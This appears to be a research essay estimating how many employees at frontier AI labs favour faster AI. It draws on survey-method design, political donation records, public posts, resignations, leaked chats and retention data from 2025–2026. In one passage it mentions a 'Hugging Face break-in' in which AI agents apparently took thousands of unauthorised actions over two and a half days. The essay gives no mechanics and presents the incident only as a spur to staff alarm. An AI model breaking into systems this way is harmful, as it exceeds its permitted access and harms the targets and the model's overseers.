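A pollster can narrow the margin by including one harmless statement that nearly everyone agrees with and another that hardly anyone does, because the totals then vary less. A standard deviation of 0.5 would halve the margin to ten points. But the statements must still hide each person's view. Anyone in the second group who agrees with all five reveals that they want faster AI, and anyone who agrees with none reveals that they don't. Wanting faster AI would be awkward to reveal at a lab whose leaders have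 called for pacing, and not wanting it would be awkward at one whose chief executive complains about warnings of doom.

The method also assumes that the fifth statement doesn't change how people respond to the other four. An employee who sees a statement about the speed of AI among statements about lunch may guess the purpose of the survey and respond to all five more cautiously.

Whether to use a list experiment therefore depends on how much people would hide. With 400 respondents and a standard deviation of 1, its typical error from chance is about ten points, against 2.5 for a direct question. It would be more accurate only if dishonest answers shifted the result of the direct question by about ten points or more, and nobody knows whether they would at any of the labs. A pollster could find out by also asking the first group the direct question after they had finished their list, then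 comparing the two results, but with samples this small only a very large gap would be distinguishable from chance.

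## Political donations by lab employees

Political donations provide evidence of what lab employees want without relying on surveys. US campaigns and political committees report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes each listed donor's name, employer, occupation and donation. Because donors give up their own money, donations are a form of revealed preference, as is choice of employer.

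Even the largest legal donation to a candidate is a small share of many lab employees' pay. One person may give a candidate at most $3,500 per election, or $7,000 over a primary and a general election. Pay at the labs often reaches the high hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, an analysis in Transformer, a publication that covers the politics of AI. For someone who earns $700,000, $7,000 is 1% of a year's pay.

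### The two sides of the 2026 midterms

Of the causes that lab employees could have funded, Leading the Future comes closest to the accelerationist view. It is a network of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, mainly from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the group's leaders said "a vast force" wanted to slow down AI deployment and that they would be the counterforce. The group opposes regulations that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). It wants one national law in place of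 separate state laws, and its spokesman says it favours a strong federal framework.

On the other side, the nonprofit Public First Action campaigns for AI safety rules. It has ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*: one for Democrats, one for Republicans, and a bipartisan one called Public First. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026, and the company's total had reached $40 million by mid-October, according to Transformer's tracker of AI money in politics. Employees who favour regulation also gave to two independent super PACs, Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance. The founders of Guardrails Alliance started it partly to counter Leading the Future.

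The two sides fought hardest over a Manhattan seat in Congress. Alex Bores, a candidate in the Democratic primary in June, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which imposes safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and pro-safety groups spent $19 million supporting him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). He lost to Micah Lasher, who promised to pursue the same agenda on AI.

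Lab employees also gave to Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, in his campaign for a San Francisco congressional seat. In October, Public First Action put another $3 million behind him, according to *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026).

Meta stayed out of this contest as a company. It planned to spend $65 million through two super PACs of its own on state-level races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

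### What staff gave

The best count of donors by lab is in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local and based on federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. The first two columns of figures below come from that article. The third uses Transformer's tracker for Anthropic, Mission Local for Google DeepMind, and *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) for OpenAI.

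| Lab | Gave to Bores | Gave to Wiener | Gave to pro-regulation super PACs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 45 people, $254,000 | 34 people, $200,000 | 7 people, $4.15 million |
| OpenAI | 16 people, $86,000 | 17 people, $93,000 | 7 people, over $415,000 |
| Google DeepMind | No figure | 4 people, $19,000 | 1 person, $250,000 |

Many people appear in more than one column, so the columns do not sum to a total for each lab. The seven Anthropic donors in the last column include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

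Donors are a tiny share of each lab's workforce. Based on the July LinkedIn headcounts, the 45 Anthropic employees who donated to Bores make up 0.8% of its staff, and the 17 OpenAI employees who donated to Wiener make up 0.16% of its staff. By comparison, almost 400 OpenAI employees eventually signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which was free to sign.

The most recent data are for Anthropic. On 17 October, Transformer's tracker showed $5.29 million in donations from its employees and listed about 180 donors, or 3% of the company. About 110 of them gave only to AnthroPAC, an employee-funded committee that Anthropic set up in April. AnthroPAC gives to both parties, so a gift to it shows support for the company's interests in Washington more than a view on the pace of AI. The other 70 or so gave to candidates or super PACs. Transformer found that by the end of March, Anthropic staff had made 302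 direct gifts to campaigns, totaling more than $880,000. The median donor had given $6,500 in all, and the median gift was $3,500, the legal maximum for one election.

OpenAI's staff had made 162 such gifts by then, worth more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors seemed to work on AI safety. The largest donor was Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society. Fearn reported that he gave at least $428,000, including $200,000 each to Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC. He said that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

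Figures for Google differ widely because they count different things. Transformer's page for the company showed $274,451 when it was copied, before the second-quarter filings came in. That total covered staff from all of Google, but only their gifts to a list of campaigns and groups connected with AI. Mission Local's figure of at least $320,000 covers only DeepMind and includes the second quarter. The largest figure, $608,000 in the second quarter of 2026, includes gifts unrelated to AI. It comes from *OpenAI Employees Dropped More Than $296K on Democrats While Republicans Got Nothing*, a story by the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation in The Western Journal.

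The same story is the only source here with figures for Meta and xAI. Meta's staff gave $245,000 in the quarter, more than 65% of it to Democrats and 22% to Republicans. Staff at xAI gave $1,641. The reporters could not tell whether Meta's and Google's donors worked on AI. Party choice is also a poor measure of views on how fast AI should advance, since each side of the AI fight backed candidates from both parties. The story's figure for Anthropic, about $1.6 million, is too low. Six Anthropic employees gave $3.15 million to Public First, which raised $3.4 million that quarter, so the count must have left out most or all of that money.

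### How many employees gave to Leading the Future

Apart from Brockman, no lab employee appears in the filings as a donor to Leading the Future. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed five donors up to the end of March 2026:

- Marc Andreessen ($25 million)
- Ben Horowitz ($25 million)
- Greg Brockman ($12.5 million)
- Anna Brockman, his wife ($12.5 million)
- the AI search company Perplexity ($100,000)

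The five gifts total $75.1 million. According to Fearn, the super PAC had reported $75.8 million in receipts by the end of June, so gifts from rank-and-file staff could have totaled at most $0.7 million by then, and some of that may be bank interest. The super PAC reported no new donations between July and September, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

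The network's other committees add no donors from the labs. As of mid-October, Transformer's tracker showed only Leading the Future itself and the investor Ron Conway as donors to Think Big, the committee that spent the money against Bores. It listed no donations to Building the Future, the newest committee, through the end of September.

An accelerationist could also have donated directly to candidates the network supported. The tracker's pages for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google list no gifts to the five Democrats, including Jesse Jackson Jr. and Ritchie Torres, on whom Think Big spent more than $1 million each. This is weaker evidence than the empty donor list, because the OpenAI and Google pages are older and the tracker may not cover every campaign.

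Public First Action and Build American AI, the nonprofit in Leading the Future's network, do not have to name their donors. A lab employee who wanted faster AI but feared colleagues' reactions could have given to Build American AI without the donation becoming public.

OpenAI's staff did influence Brockman's own giving. He and his wife had pledged $50 million to the super PAC Leading the Future and had paid half. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that around the end of September he told staff he had no plans to give the rest, calling the matter "so much of a distraction". Hashim and Irwin attributed this to a backlash among employees, which they thought their own publication's reporting had helped cause. The reversal shows that the super PAC's opponents were numerous or determined, but it doesn't show how many there were, because Brockman might have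 given way to 50 angry senior researchers as readily as to half the company.

### Why the number of donors matters more than the sum

Google DeepMind's total depends the most on a single donor. Mission Local traced at least $320,000 in donations to the lab's employees, and $250,000 of that (up to 78%) came from one software engineer, Kate Woolverton, who gave it to Public First.

Suppose that 20 other DeepMind employees gave the remaining $70,000 in equal amounts, ten to candidates who favour regulation and ten to candidates who oppose it. Pro-regulation causes would then have received 89% of the money from 52% of the donors. If Woolverton had instead given her $250,000 to Leading the Future, those causes would have received 11% of the money from 48% of the donors. Her choice alone would change the share of money by 78 percentage points and the share of donors by five.

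The same problem distorts OpenAI's figures in the opposite direction. An older copy of Transformer's page for the company, from about June, named 13 donors and put employee donations at $12.6 million. Brockman's gift to Leading the Future made up 99% of that, so the dollar total suggests that OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly backed light regulation, even though none of the other 12 donors gave to the group.

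Six people at Anthropic gave 78% of the $5.29 million through gifts to super PACs. All six favoured regulation, as did most of the smaller donors, so for Anthropic the two measures agree. This agreement doesn't show whether employees who didn't donate also favoured regulation.

Counting donors also introduces errors, though smaller ones. Transformer matches people to companies by the employer named in the filing, and one person appeared as an OpenAI employee on $17,500 of gifts despite having left for Anthropic in 2024. Spouses aren't listed under the company, so the OpenAI page omits Anna Brockman's $12.5 million.

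### What a gift says about the donor

As with the SB 1047 statement, supporting AI rules is different from wanting AI to slow down. Gold (2026), in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*, quoted Anthropic's reasons for its $20 million donation, which included wanting regulation that would "keep America ahead in the AI race", an aim that an accelerationist could share.

Donors often give reasons narrower than a view on how fast AI should advance. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind safety researcher who accounted for at least half of its staff's donations to Wiener, told Mission Local that he gave partly because no federal law makes labs report cybersecurity incidents to the government. People with any view on speed could share that concern. Turner had also resigned publicly over DeepMind's AI contract with the Pentagon.

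Candidates also have positions on many issues besides AI. Transformer's page for Google lists 46 gifts, averaging about $760, to Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan. El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI in October, but these donors had given at least six months earlier, and many of them probably cared more about other issues, so their gifts don't show that they opposed acceleration. Six senior Google employees gave $18,500 to Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator whom the pro-safety network also supported. Executives at large companies often give to sitting senators, so these gifts are weak evidence that the six wanted tighter AI rules.

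A gift to Leading the Future would be stronger evidence of accelerationist views, since the group exists to oppose rules that delay AI. But the donor might simply prefer one national law to 50 state laws. Brockman wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation", and in September 2026 he signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump on OpenAI's behalf.

As with the open letters, donations that go against an employer's leadership reveal more about employees' views than donations that follow it. The OpenAI employees who donated were opposing their company's president, Greg Brockman, under their own names. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* says that employees are free to donate and speak only for themselves when they do. This may have reassured some of them, but nobody at OpenAI could have thought that a gift to Guardrails Alliance would please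 Brockman.

### Why most staff gave nothing

At least 97% of each lab's staff do not appear among the donors, and their absence is as hard to interpret as it was with the open letters. Some of them are not allowed to donate, because US law bars foreign citizens without permanent residence from giving to US elections, and the labs employ many people on work visas. If 400 of a lab's 1,000 employees cannot give and 12 of the others do, the donors are 1.2% of staff but 2% of those allowed to give. At Google DeepMind, which is based in London, most of the staff may be ineligible. The ban applies regardless of a person's views, so it lowers the number of donors without obviously biasing the sample, unless opinion differs between nationalities.

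Small donors can also go unlisted, because the FEC requires committees to name donors only once a person's gifts to that committee pass $200. An engineer who gave Bores $50 might not appear. This affects both sides, but probably the pro-regulation candidates more, since people rarely give small amounts to a super PAC that already has $75 million.

That difference in scale is one reason to expect few accelerationists among the donors. A gift of $7,000 would have increased Leading the Future's receipts by about 0.01%, and Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz had already paid for its advertisements. The same $7,000 is worth much more to a candidate, who can use it for staff and rallies, while a super PAC can't coordinate with the campaign it supports. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* made this case, explaining that candidates prefer such "hard money" to a super PAC's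 spending. An accelerationist at OpenAI could reasonably have decided that the other side needed volunteers and donors more than his own, which billionaires were already funding.

People on the pro-regulation side were also asked to donate. Transformer found many posts about political giving on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. Several urged support for the candidates who received the most from Anthropic's employees. The analysis also attributed the donations partly to the influence of effective altruism. As with *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees most likely to be asked were probably among the least likely to be accelerationists.

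Many donors also signed the open letters. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who called for a coordinated slowdown when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, gave $14,000 to Bores and Wiener. Nicholas Joseph and Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic both signed and donated. Jan Leike, who signed the 2024 statement for SB 1047, gave $600,000 to the three super PACs in the Public First network. The donations show that these people meant what they signed, but mostly don't identify other employees who share their view.

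### From donors to the share of accelerationists

Even if no accelerationist ever gave to a pro-regulation cause, donations would rule out few employees. About 70 people at Anthropic gave to candidates or super PACs, and excluding all of them would still leave about 99% of the company as possible accelerationists.

Comparing donors on the two sides gives a tighter limit on the accelerationist share of staff, but only with a further assumption. At least 17 rank-and-file OpenAI employees gave to a pro-regulation candidate, and none are known to have given to Leading the Future. Suppose that accelerationists were as willing as everyone else to spend money on their side, and that none of the 17 was an accelerationist. The donors would then be a random sample of opinion at the company, and if more than 16% of staff were accelerationists, a sample of 17 would have less than a 5% chance of including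 none.

Accelerationists were probably much less willing to give, for the reasons above. If they were one-tenth as likely to donate as other employees, the same 17 donors would be compatible with an accelerationist share of up to 66%. If they saw no point in donating, the donations would set no upper limit on their share. The comparison also assumes that each donor decided independently, but several of them work on safety and probably know one another. If ten of the 17 gave because a colleague asked them to, only seven decisions would be independent, and the 16% limit would rise to 35% even if accelerationists were as willing to give as other employees.

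## Public statements, resignations and leaked conversations

Donation records show where a few hundred lab employees gave money, but seldom why. Posts, resignation letters and leaked chats contain people's reasons in their own words. But they come only from people who chose to speak, a few of whom reach very large audiences. When the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic on 8 September 2026, his post drew more than 150 million views, according to The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

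### Employees who argued for speed

Lab employees who argued for maximum speed under their own names are hard to find. Some staff probably put "e/acc" in their profiles in 2023, when the label was fashionable, but nobody seems to have kept a list. Will DePue's logo for the movement suggests sympathy but isn't an argument for maximum speed, and Altman's 2022 boast to Beff Jezos is little evidence of his staff's views.

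Short posts are also easy to misread. In the summer of 2026, a colleague of Altman's known as Tibo listed ways people would notice that OpenAI had developed "really good models", including "things getting faster". Altman replied, "it could be faster." Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quoted the exchange under the heading "Full Speed Ahead" as an example of what people at the labs think. Altman may have been wishing for faster progress, joking or promising quicker software. Weeks later he told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other labs.

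Michael Druggan, whom xAI fired in 2025, seems to be the only named lab employee who has openly welcomed the replacement of humans by AI. TechIssuesToday reported that he belonged to the "worthy successor" movement, whose members think advanced AI may matter more morally than people do. When another user wrote that he would prefer his child to live, Druggan answered, "Selfish tbh" (to be honest). He said xAI had fired him over posts about his "stance on AI philosophy".

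Druggan's posts concern who should inherit the future, not how soon, and even within his movement, support for succession does not always mean support for speed. Daniel Faggella, who popularised the phrase "worthy successor", backed the 2026 pacing statement. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduced, he called hurling uncontrollable AI into the world a "terrible extreme", as he did international tyranny, and placed the statement near the middle between them. The most quoted defence of succession comes from outside the frontier labs, from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he said that if humans really were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK" for them to go.

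Few lab employees publicly opposed pacing in 2026. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) noted that some people inside the industry, including at Google DeepMind, had dismissed the statement as virtue signalling. It listed a post by Samira Khan that accused the signers of signalling moral superiority without understanding the problem or taking action. This complaint is about the signers' seriousness, and someone who wanted a real slowdown but thought the statement a poor substitute for one could also have made it.

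### Roon and the magic button

Roon, a pseudonymous member of OpenAI's technical staff, looks like the clearest case of an accelerationist who changed sides. In early 2024 he posted that "things are accelerating", that almost nothing had to change for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive, and that worrying about the date was idle anxiety. He also said that he, half his colleagues and Altman could drop dead and AGI would still happen. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, replied that AGI was not inevitable, because it needs hordes of highly paid engineers and a supply of very complex hardware.

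Connor Leahy, a prominent campaigner on AI risk, accused Roon of surrendering to a force he could resist, and named e/acc as the most cartoonish example of that attitude. Roon replied, "I'm not 'e/acc'", and said he was repelled by the idea of letting the strongest replicator win. Mowshowitz reproduced the reply in *Read the Roon*. Roon described himself as generally optimistic about AI. When a planned release had worried him, he had gone to OpenAI's leaders, and each time he had concluded he was wrong to worry. During the crisis of November 2023, he had reminded people that alignment research was vital.

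In his 2024 posts, Roon mostly predicted that nobody could stop AGI. Accelerationists believe that stopping it would do harm, which is a different claim. Anyone who classified his posts from that winter by tone would probably still have counted him as an accelerationist.

In July 2026 Roon signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked only for the means to slow AI down later. He apparently went further in a separate post. According to The AI Daily Brief's summary, he said he would press a magic button for a global slowdown of AI capabilities today. The summary leaves out any conditions he may have attached.

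A magic button would remove the obstacle he described in 2024, since it works immediately and everyone has to obey it. Someone who thinks a slowdown is desirable but impossible could have written both posts without changing his mind. He does seem to have become more pessimistic. In August he wrote that the world gets only one machine intelligence singularity (the point at which AI progress runs away from human control) and that living through it "bodes poorly in some ways". People who took him for e/acc in 2024 misread him, but his wish for a slowdown may still be new. Nobody seems to have asked him about a button in 2024, so we can't tell how much his views have changed.

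### Vie McCoy and other changes of mind

Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, is a better example of a real shift. In a long post about signing *Pacing the Frontier*, McCoy called it the first letter of its kind to be "meaningfully reasonable", which implies a low opinion of the earlier ones. McCoy's reasons for signing were that the labs could not create the institutions for a coordinated slowdown by themselves, and that recent events had shown that alignment needed more resources "than we thought".

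McCoy still favored speed. In the post, McCoy rejects stopping, hopes for many artificial superintelligences living alongside humans, and tells accelerationist followers that "I stand with you on the side of eliminating death and disease". McCoy explicitly supports pacing only for now. Someone who accepts deliberate slowing is not an accelerationist, so McCoy was not one in July 2026, but might have been one a year earlier or become one a year later. McCoy's followers also don't show what OpenAI employees think, since anyone can follow an account.

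Some of McCoy's colleagues described a change more directly. Geoff Penington wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, "and right now I kind of wish it was harder". This sort of change in views about speed wouldn't show up in a count of signatures, since he might have signed before or after it. Mo Bavarian, who has worked for years on making OpenAI's models more capable, wrote that he had once privately thought it premature to work on alignment and now considered it the most critical problem. His change, at least in the passage Mowshowitz quoted, concerned alignment and not speed.

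Jakub Pachocki resigned from OpenAI in November 2023 in protest at Altman's dismissal, so he was one of the employees to whom The Free Press's source attributed an "e/acc mindset". He is now the company's chief scientist. In September 2026 he wrote that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one takes in how serious the stakes are. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His 2023 resignation doesn't show whether he held the view the source attributed to him and later changed his mind, or never held it.

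Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he and most of the signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". They expect progress to speed up dramatically once AI systems do their own research, and they want to limit that speedup. Mowshowitz argued that many opponents of the statement say they want AI to go fast but expect so little from it that the pace they have in mind is no faster than the one the signers would accept.

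If Ball is right, the labels can be very misleading. He might tell a pollster that AI should progress faster than it does today, yet he would not be an accelerationist, because he accepts deliberate slowing. Someone who calls for full speed ahead but expects modest gains might be content with less progress than Ball is.

### The Hugging Face incident and the group chats

CNN noted that the pacing statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and The AI Daily Brief described the break-in as almost certainly the statement's main catalyst. Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took over two and a half days. McCoy's "recent events" almost certainly include the break-in, and Bavarian named it as one reason he felt he was on "the eve of singularity".

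The incident can't be the whole explanation. In June, before the break-in, Anthropic had called for a way to pause AI worldwide, and many of the staff who signed had worried about AI for years. Nobody polled lab staff both before and after July, so the size of the effect is unknown. Staff may also have become more willing to talk without becoming more worried. Leahy, by then the US director of ControlAI, which lobbies for regulation, said people had kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist, and "now there's a bit of a dam break".

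Coxon, who resigned after working at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In an interview he described his decision to resign as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped, and said incidents like the Hugging Face hack had added to his concerns.

Coxon's former colleagues at Anthropic discussed him in a group chat seen by The New York Times. *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, the newspaper's report by Isaac and Conger, quotes one employee as writing, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public, and called that a good thing. A fuller copy of the report in The Irish Times says researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google also discussed his posts, in office channels and encrypted chats and at private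 dinners.

Isaac and Conger's article drew on a dozen employees across the companies. Six said that some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. Nine described gatherings after the Hugging Face incident at which staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed what to do, and many of those present agreed that companies were building AI too rapidly. The six were reporting what other people had said. They may have held the same opinions, but the article does not show that half of the sources wanted a pause or that the other half did not.

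Twelve people are about 0.05% of the roughly 26,000 whom LinkedIn listed at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that July. If only 1% of employees had wanted a pause, the three labs would still have employed about 260 such people, more than enough to supply the sources for an article and the members of several group chats. The report is good evidence that organised concern exists at several labs and that it reached senior management, but it doesn't help much in judging whether 1% or 50% of employees wanted a pause.

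The "we" in the Anthropic chat has the same weakness, because it refers to the chat's members, who had presumably joined because they shared an interest. Nobody has published how many members there were. Two of Isaac and Conger's sources said some workers joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed and the private AI safety chats they belonged to. This suggests that the same people appear in much of the evidence. A researcher who signed the 2024 statement on SB 1047, signed again in 2026, gave money to Alex Bores and talked to a reporter would be counted four times.

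Other staff spoke openly that week. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and putting the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, had written after signing the pacing statement that he saw about a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, though he called his numbers very approximate. At Google DeepMind, Andreas Kirsch said he was worried that AI would kill everyone. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down.

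Of these four, only Steele directly addressed speed in the words reporters quoted from that week, though Thomas made his position clear by signing in July. By saying "we," Hubinger was also making a claim about his colleagues, as was Coxon when he said, according to The Business Times, that AI's own builders think it could kill everyone before the decade is over. Both men knew many lab researchers, and they are better witnesses than the unnamed person who told The Free Press that nearly all of OpenAI was e/acc. But they had worked among different people from that source, and three confident accounts of what "everyone" in the labs believes can't all be accurate unless opinion reversed completely in three years.

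Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon's post. It had begun as a small side project to get "stronger safeguards" and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She wrote that lab employees might be asking whether they too should leave, and urged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The coalition does not seem to have published how many members it has. An employee who wanted a careful company to make fast progress could also support its aims.

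### Why people resign, and why others stay

Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than posting, so a protest resignation is strong evidence of sincerity. It is weaker evidence of someone's views on the pace of AI development, because people resign for many reasons and journalists group them together. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes a February wave of departures by people alarmed about safety, ethics and companies "moving too fast". Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril" but did not say exactly why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Two co-founders of xAI quit within 24 hours of each other, and the article gives no reason for either. It does not report that any of the four left because AI was advancing too quickly.

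Coxon did give that reason. Two other researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind spoke out two days after him, according to The Business Times. They shared his concern about the pace and asked AI companies to be more open about the risks.

Many people who are equally frightened stay. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon but remained at Anthropic. Some stay because they think having a careful lab at the frontier is better than not having one, and others because they work on safety. The former lab researcher Geoffrey Irving rejected part of this reasoning. He argued that the danger had grown so great that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier lab, and that one person or lab stopping makes it easier for others to stop. Researchers who disagree with him may still want every lab to slow down.

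What researchers work on is no clearer a guide to their opinions. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit arm, wrote in August 2026 that as far as he knew, about 20 of more than 1,000 OpenAI researchers were working on how to align and control self-improving AI. He wanted leaders to move more researchers to that work, and doubted that they would unless researchers pushed "with their voices and feet". The ratio is weak evidence that the rest preferred speed, because managers assign most of the work. Bavarian, for example, called alignment the most critical problem but had built his career on capabilities.

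### Whom employers and reporters leave out

xAI's rules on speech seem to have discouraged employees from expressing a range of opinions. The company fired Druggan over posts about AI succession. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025 for complaining that it neglected safety, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. Another employee, Benjamin De Kraker, said xAI had told him to delete a post expressing his personal opinion or lose his job, because he had mentioned its unreleased model, Grok 3. According to Windows Central, he objected that the company had already publicly acknowledged the model. These are Kim's and De Kraker's own accounts. Even so, a sensible xAI engineer would have concluded that it was safest to post nothing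 about AI, whether for or against faster development.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who want to report dangers, surveyed employees of frontier developers about what holds them back, as its founder explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. Employees who own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic also have a financial reason not to frighten investors, because both companies filed confidentially to go public in 2026.

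Since September 2026, accelerationists may have faced most of the pressure at those two companies. Amodei had published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman had told staff that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal. An engineer who disagreed with both men would have had to say so in a workforce where the employees whose views were known were alarmed. Isaac and Conger quote no employee who opposed slowing down. They may have found none, none may have wanted to talk, or a report about workers urging caution may not have had room for one. They did report that executives feared antitrust trouble if the labs agreed to slow down together, but an employee who hesitates for that reason is not an accelerationist.

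People on the cautious side are missing from the public evidence for more mundane reasons. *We Should Slow Down*, an August 2026 blog post, opens with its writer's regret at not having signed the pacing petition, which circulated during a vacation. The writer was "categorically in favor" of it and wanted to slow down so that society could adapt. Anyone inferring opinion from the list of signers would have missed this person, and most people in the same position don't write a blog post about it.

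### Fifty loud accounts

A small group can make a company appear to have a single culture. Suppose a lab employs 10,000 people, close to LinkedIn's count for OpenAI. Fifty of them want AI as fast as possible and post about it 20 times a week each. Another 200 are cautious and post once a week. The remaining 9,750 never post about AI.

Someone who follows all the lab's staff online will see 1,200 posts a week, of which 1,000, or 83%, call for faster AI development. Those 1,000 posts come from 50 of the 250 accounts, or 20%. The 50 known accelerationists make up 0.5% of the company's 10,000 employees, but the true share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 98%, depending on what the 9,750 who don't post think. Outsiders may get an impression even more lopsided than 83%, because reporters will probably quote the most fluent of the 50, and the most widely shared posts will reach far more readers than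 the rest.

Now suppose that an accident alarms 40 of the 50, who keep posting at the same rate but call for caution. Posts in favour of speed fall from 83% to 17%, and a reader would reasonably report that the company had turned against acceleration, though only 0.4% of its staff had changed their minds. If the 40 had kept their opinions and simply stopped posting, the split would be 50–50, and the same reader would think the company was divided, though nobody had changed their mind.

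## Hiring, retention and moves between labs

Outsiders can see where employees work, even if those employees never post about AI. A job takes up far more of a person's life than a signature or a donation, so it looks like the strongest form of revealed preference. On this view, people who think AI is moving too fast would avoid or leave the labs that push hardest, and those who stay would lean accelerationist.

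### The self-selection argument

The argument needs four premises:

- Employees can tell which labs push hardest.
- Employees who dislike the pace can afford to leave.
- They care about the pace more than about the other things the job offers.
- They think that leaving does more good than staying.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum claims in *What could be more topical on the EAF* that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models that it described as advancing the frontier. If the critic is right, some cautious people joined one of the fastest labs because they thought it would hold back.

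Leaving can also be very expensive. Labs pay partly in shares that vest (become the employee's own) over several years, and employees who quit forfeit the unvested shares. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) estimated that $100,000 of Anthropic shares granted in 2023 had grown to about $23 million on paper, before dilution and limits on selling. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he gave up a sum worth at least 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign a non-disparagement agreement, The Decoder reported. His case shows that a worried employee may accept such a loss, but nobody knows how many equally worried colleagues faced the same loss and stayed.

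Foreign employees on visas tied to their jobs usually have to find another sponsor soon after quitting, and the most likely one is another AI company. Some labs have used very high pay and strict non-compete agreements to try to keep researchers from leaving, according to Fortune (2025).

People also stay for the work itself. Researchers told Axios (*AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026) that they care about computing power, influence over what their company builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. Few employers outside the frontier labs can match their computing power. Some researchers also fear that AI will soon automate their work and want to earn as much as they can first. That motive should be strongest in people who expect rapid progress, whether they welcome it or dread it.

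The premise cautious employees are most likely to reject is that leaving does more good than staying. Evan Hubinger, for example, stayed at Anthropic despite fearing that AI could kill everyone. If someone thinks a careful person inside a lab can reduce the risk, being more alarmed gives them more reason to join.

Another reason staff might still lean towards racing is that working at a lab changes people. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that majority opinion and employees' own incentives shape what seems reasonable inside a company, so he was not surprised that labs conclude humanity is better off if they win. But an employee who believes this wants their own lab to finish first, and might happily accept a slower race.

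### Who stays and who leaves

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a report by a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The firm calculated the share of each company's hires who were still there after two years. Zeki Data, a British data company, later tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies and gave its results to Nolan (2026) for *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. The first column of figures below is SignalFire's and the other two are Zeki's.

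| Company | Hires still there after two years | Researchers and engineers who joined for each one who left | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | No figure |

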